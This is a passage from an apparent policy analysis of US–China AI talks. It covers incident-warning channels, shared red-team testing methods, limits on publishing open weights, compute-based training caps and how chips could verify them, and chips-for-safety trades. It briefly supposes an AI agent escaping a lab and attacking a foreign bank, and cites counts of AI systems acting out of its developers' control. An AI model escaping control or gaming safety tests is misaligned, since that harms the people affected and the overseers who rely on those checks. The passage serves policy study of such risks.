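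People at such meetings can explore proposals that an official could not raise without seeming to endorse them. But they cannot commit a government or a company, and most of them already worry about AI. The red lines show that leading Chinese and Western scientists can agree on which dangers matter most. It is much harder to specify a test that shows when a model is about to cross a red line.

Employees of American labs made a more direct appeal in their July 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Their case in Washington would be stronger if China also accepted a common pace. Bessent has said that labs can slow down whenever they like, which is true of each lab but does not address its fear of falling behind.

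### Who can keep a promise

Beijing can make its labs keep a promise more easily than Washington can, because Chinese labs depend on the goodwill of their regulators. If Xi agreed that they would stop publishing the weights of certain models, they would almost certainly comply. Proving that they had complied would be harder, because China has few independent journalists, courts or legislators who could expose a secret exception, especially in military research.

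In the United States, a president can use export law to stop a particular model within hours, but the regular review of new models is voluntary. A general limit on training would probably need an act of Congress, and a formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. If a promise rested only on the president's authority, the next president could drop it, as Trump dropped Biden's order on safety reporting. Much also depends on Trump and Xi personally. According to Ng, Trump made a friendly remark to Xi in Shenzhen that there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

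Although China is better placed to carry out a promise, an American lab would find it difficult to hide a breach, because listed companies publish accounts, employees resign in public, and California requires safety disclosures. The United States can therefore show more easily than China that it has kept a promise.

Each country can also observe different things about the other. American and British testers could examine Kimi K3 because Moonshot released it. Chinese officials cannot examine Claude as thoroughly, because Anthropic keeps the weights private and does not sell the model in China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Washington knows less about China's computing power, because Chinese data centres disclose little and many of their chips are smuggled. Neither government can see the other country's unreleased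 models.

### Warnings about incidents

A warning channel would require only that each government name an office that answers at any hour and that the two agree on what to report. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, promising to notify each other at once of an accident that might involve a nuclear explosion. If an AI agent escaped a lab in California and attacked a Chinese bank, a prompt message from Washington could keep Beijing from treating the incident as an American attack.

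Neither government has published the details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) adds that nobody has explained which incidents would count. Wang sees a dispute over who defines a serious threat, because China does not want Washington to do so alone.

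The threshold for reporting incidents matters because minor ones are common. A British research group counted 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. If each government reported every case, officials on the other side would soon stop reading the messages. One workable rule would be to report any incident in which an AI system damages computers in the other country or spreads beyond its developer's control.

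Governments can warn each other promptly about AI incidents only if they learn of them quickly themselves. No US federal law requires AI developers to report such incidents, and California's 15-day deadline for most reports is too slow. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 generally give network operators hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents. Washington would need a similar requirement before it could promise Beijing prompt warnings.

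Nobody can verify that a government has reported everything, although a later leak or investigation would expose some omissions. The channel could also fail when it was needed, as when China's defence minister refused a call from the Pentagon after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A warning channel would not have helped with the cargo ship, because the Americans did not know their information was wrong. The planned memorandum on military crisis communication is better suited to that kind of danger.

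Even so, the case for the channel is strong. It costs almost nothing, reveals few secrets and does not require either country to slow its AI development. The main risk is that leaders will point to it as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

### Shared methods for testing models

Singer thinks the talks should begin with how to test models for extreme risks. Officials could compare ways of organising red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. Each side would keep secret its specialist knowledge in fields like biology and its most sensitive methods, such as how it gets models to disclose dangerous data. Singer would also include the labs, because they know their models best, while taking into account that they have their own interests.

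Sheehan calls this kind of work safety "in parallel". Each country would adopt a test because it found the test useful, without demanding anything in return, so neither would have a reason to drop the test just because the other did. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has already built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's.

There are good reasons for caution. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass, so the two countries should share their methods but keep the questions secret. A good test of whether a model can help to build a weapon also reveals something about building weapons. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials value the talks partly because they could reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities. Because that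 argument is public, it gives Chinese officials a reason to send people who will tell the Americans very little.

Washington has classified its test of AI models' hacking ability, which makes it harder to share with China. It could still share general methods or work with China on new tests. Either country can easily check the other's results for open-weight models by downloading the model and repeating the test. To test a closed American model, China would need supervised access, which the lab would have to grant.

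A further step would be to agree on what a lab must do before releasing a model. Gilad Abiri, who has criticised the use of the race as an excuse for deregulation, argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should cover this next. The two countries would then share requirements for labs as well as testing methods. The United States would have to change more, because China already requires checks before a chatbot's public launch. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

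### Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists

Bessent's original aim is appealing because neither government benefits if a criminal gang uses AI to empty banks or a terrorist group uses it to make a virus. The two countries already cooperate against drug trafficking and online fraud, although they distrust each other on much else.

For closed models, labs would have to protect their weights from theft, check the identity of customers who want access to the most dangerous abilities, and share information about suspicious accounts. Open-weight models are the harder problem, because customer checks are useless if anyone can download the model. An effective agreement would therefore have to stop labs from publishing the weights of models above some level of danger.

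Such a rule would hurt Chinese labs much more than American ones, because Chinese labs rely on open models to win users abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to accept it as an attempt to hold back China's industry in the name of safety. Washington would also be asking for something it does not require at home, since its 2025 AI Action Plan encourages open models.

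But the problem is becoming urgent, because one forecast mentioned earlier has Chinese models matching Mythos Preview in about March 2027. If a lab published the weights of such a model, criminals could get the hacking ability that Anthropic had tried to keep from them. China's commerce ministry has already discussed limits on the most advanced models with several companies, so Beijing may adopt a similar rule for its own reasons. A ban covering only models proven to be able to help with major cyberattacks or biological weapons would leave most of the open-model business unaffected.

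Compliance would be unusually easy to check, because everyone can see when a lab publishes a model. Stolen weights are much harder to track. The agreement also would not cover the two states' own hackers. Bessent said in November that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models and called the American lead the best defence against them. As long as each government regards the other as a leading cyber threat, it will hesitate to say which attacks worry it most.

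### Limits on training

A limit on training could slow the race, unlike the milder measures. The two countries could, for example, agree that no lab may train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power until it has passed safety tests. Each lab would then know that its rivals faced the same delay. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to constrain China's AI development somewhat, in return for modest constraints on American capabilities.

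Verification would need to start with the chips. California counts a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision that labs commonly use for training, but perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Reaching that threshold would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips.

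A data centre of that size would use about 60 megawatts. Satellites could find the building, but they could not show whether its chips were training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The lab would keep training records, which inspectors would check against the snapshots. Governments would also track sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

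That last condition is already unmet. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, enough for 22 such data centres. Huawei's chips would need the same monitoring, and both countries would have to admit inspectors to sites that may also be used for military work.

A limit based on computing power would also soon be outdated. DeepSeek trained V3 on only about 2,000 chips, and better methods will let labs build more capable models with less computing power. Each government also has a political objection. China would be accepting second place if the limit preserved the current ranking, while the United States would be giving up some of its advantage in chips. MacCarthy and Schonander think even red lines must wait until regular exchanges have restored some trust.

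Their caution fits the politics of December 2026, but it could leave the two countries unprepared if AI begins to improve itself quickly, because inspection systems take years to build. They could start designing and testing these systems now without agreeing to any limit. That would also respond to the lab employees' request for the means to slow down if it became necessary.

### Chips in return for safety

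Washington could also ease its chip controls if China accepted stronger safety rules. This idea is attractive because Chinese labs clearly want chips. The American government has already traded access to technology for rare earths and for a share of Nvidia's revenue, so it is hard to argue that such controls are non-negotiable.

Singer rejects the exchange, and McGuire, like MacCarthy and Schonander, wants to keep chip controls out of the talks. The best argument for their position is that a shipped chip works for years, while a government can abandon a safety promise the next day. Checking whether a lab has been careful is also harder than counting a shipment of magnets. More chips would also help Chinese labs train the powerful models that the promise was supposed to make safe. And if China learned that it could get chips by promising safety, it would have a reason to withhold precautions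 that it might otherwise take for its own sake.

Beijing may not want the H200 chips that Washington is most likely to offer. It left about 600,000 approved H200s in Hong Kong because it wanted to protect its own chip industry. It would probably ask for better chips or chipmaking machines, which would be much harder to justify in Congress.

Rented computing power would be safer to trade than chips. A Chinese lab could use advanced chips in a data centre in a third country, under agreed monitoring, and the operator could cut off access if the lab broke the rules. Washington would keep its leverage after the deal began, and inspectors would see more of the lab's work. But Chinese security officials would dislike foreign monitoring, and the November rule on remote access makes such arrangements harder at a time when they might have been useful.
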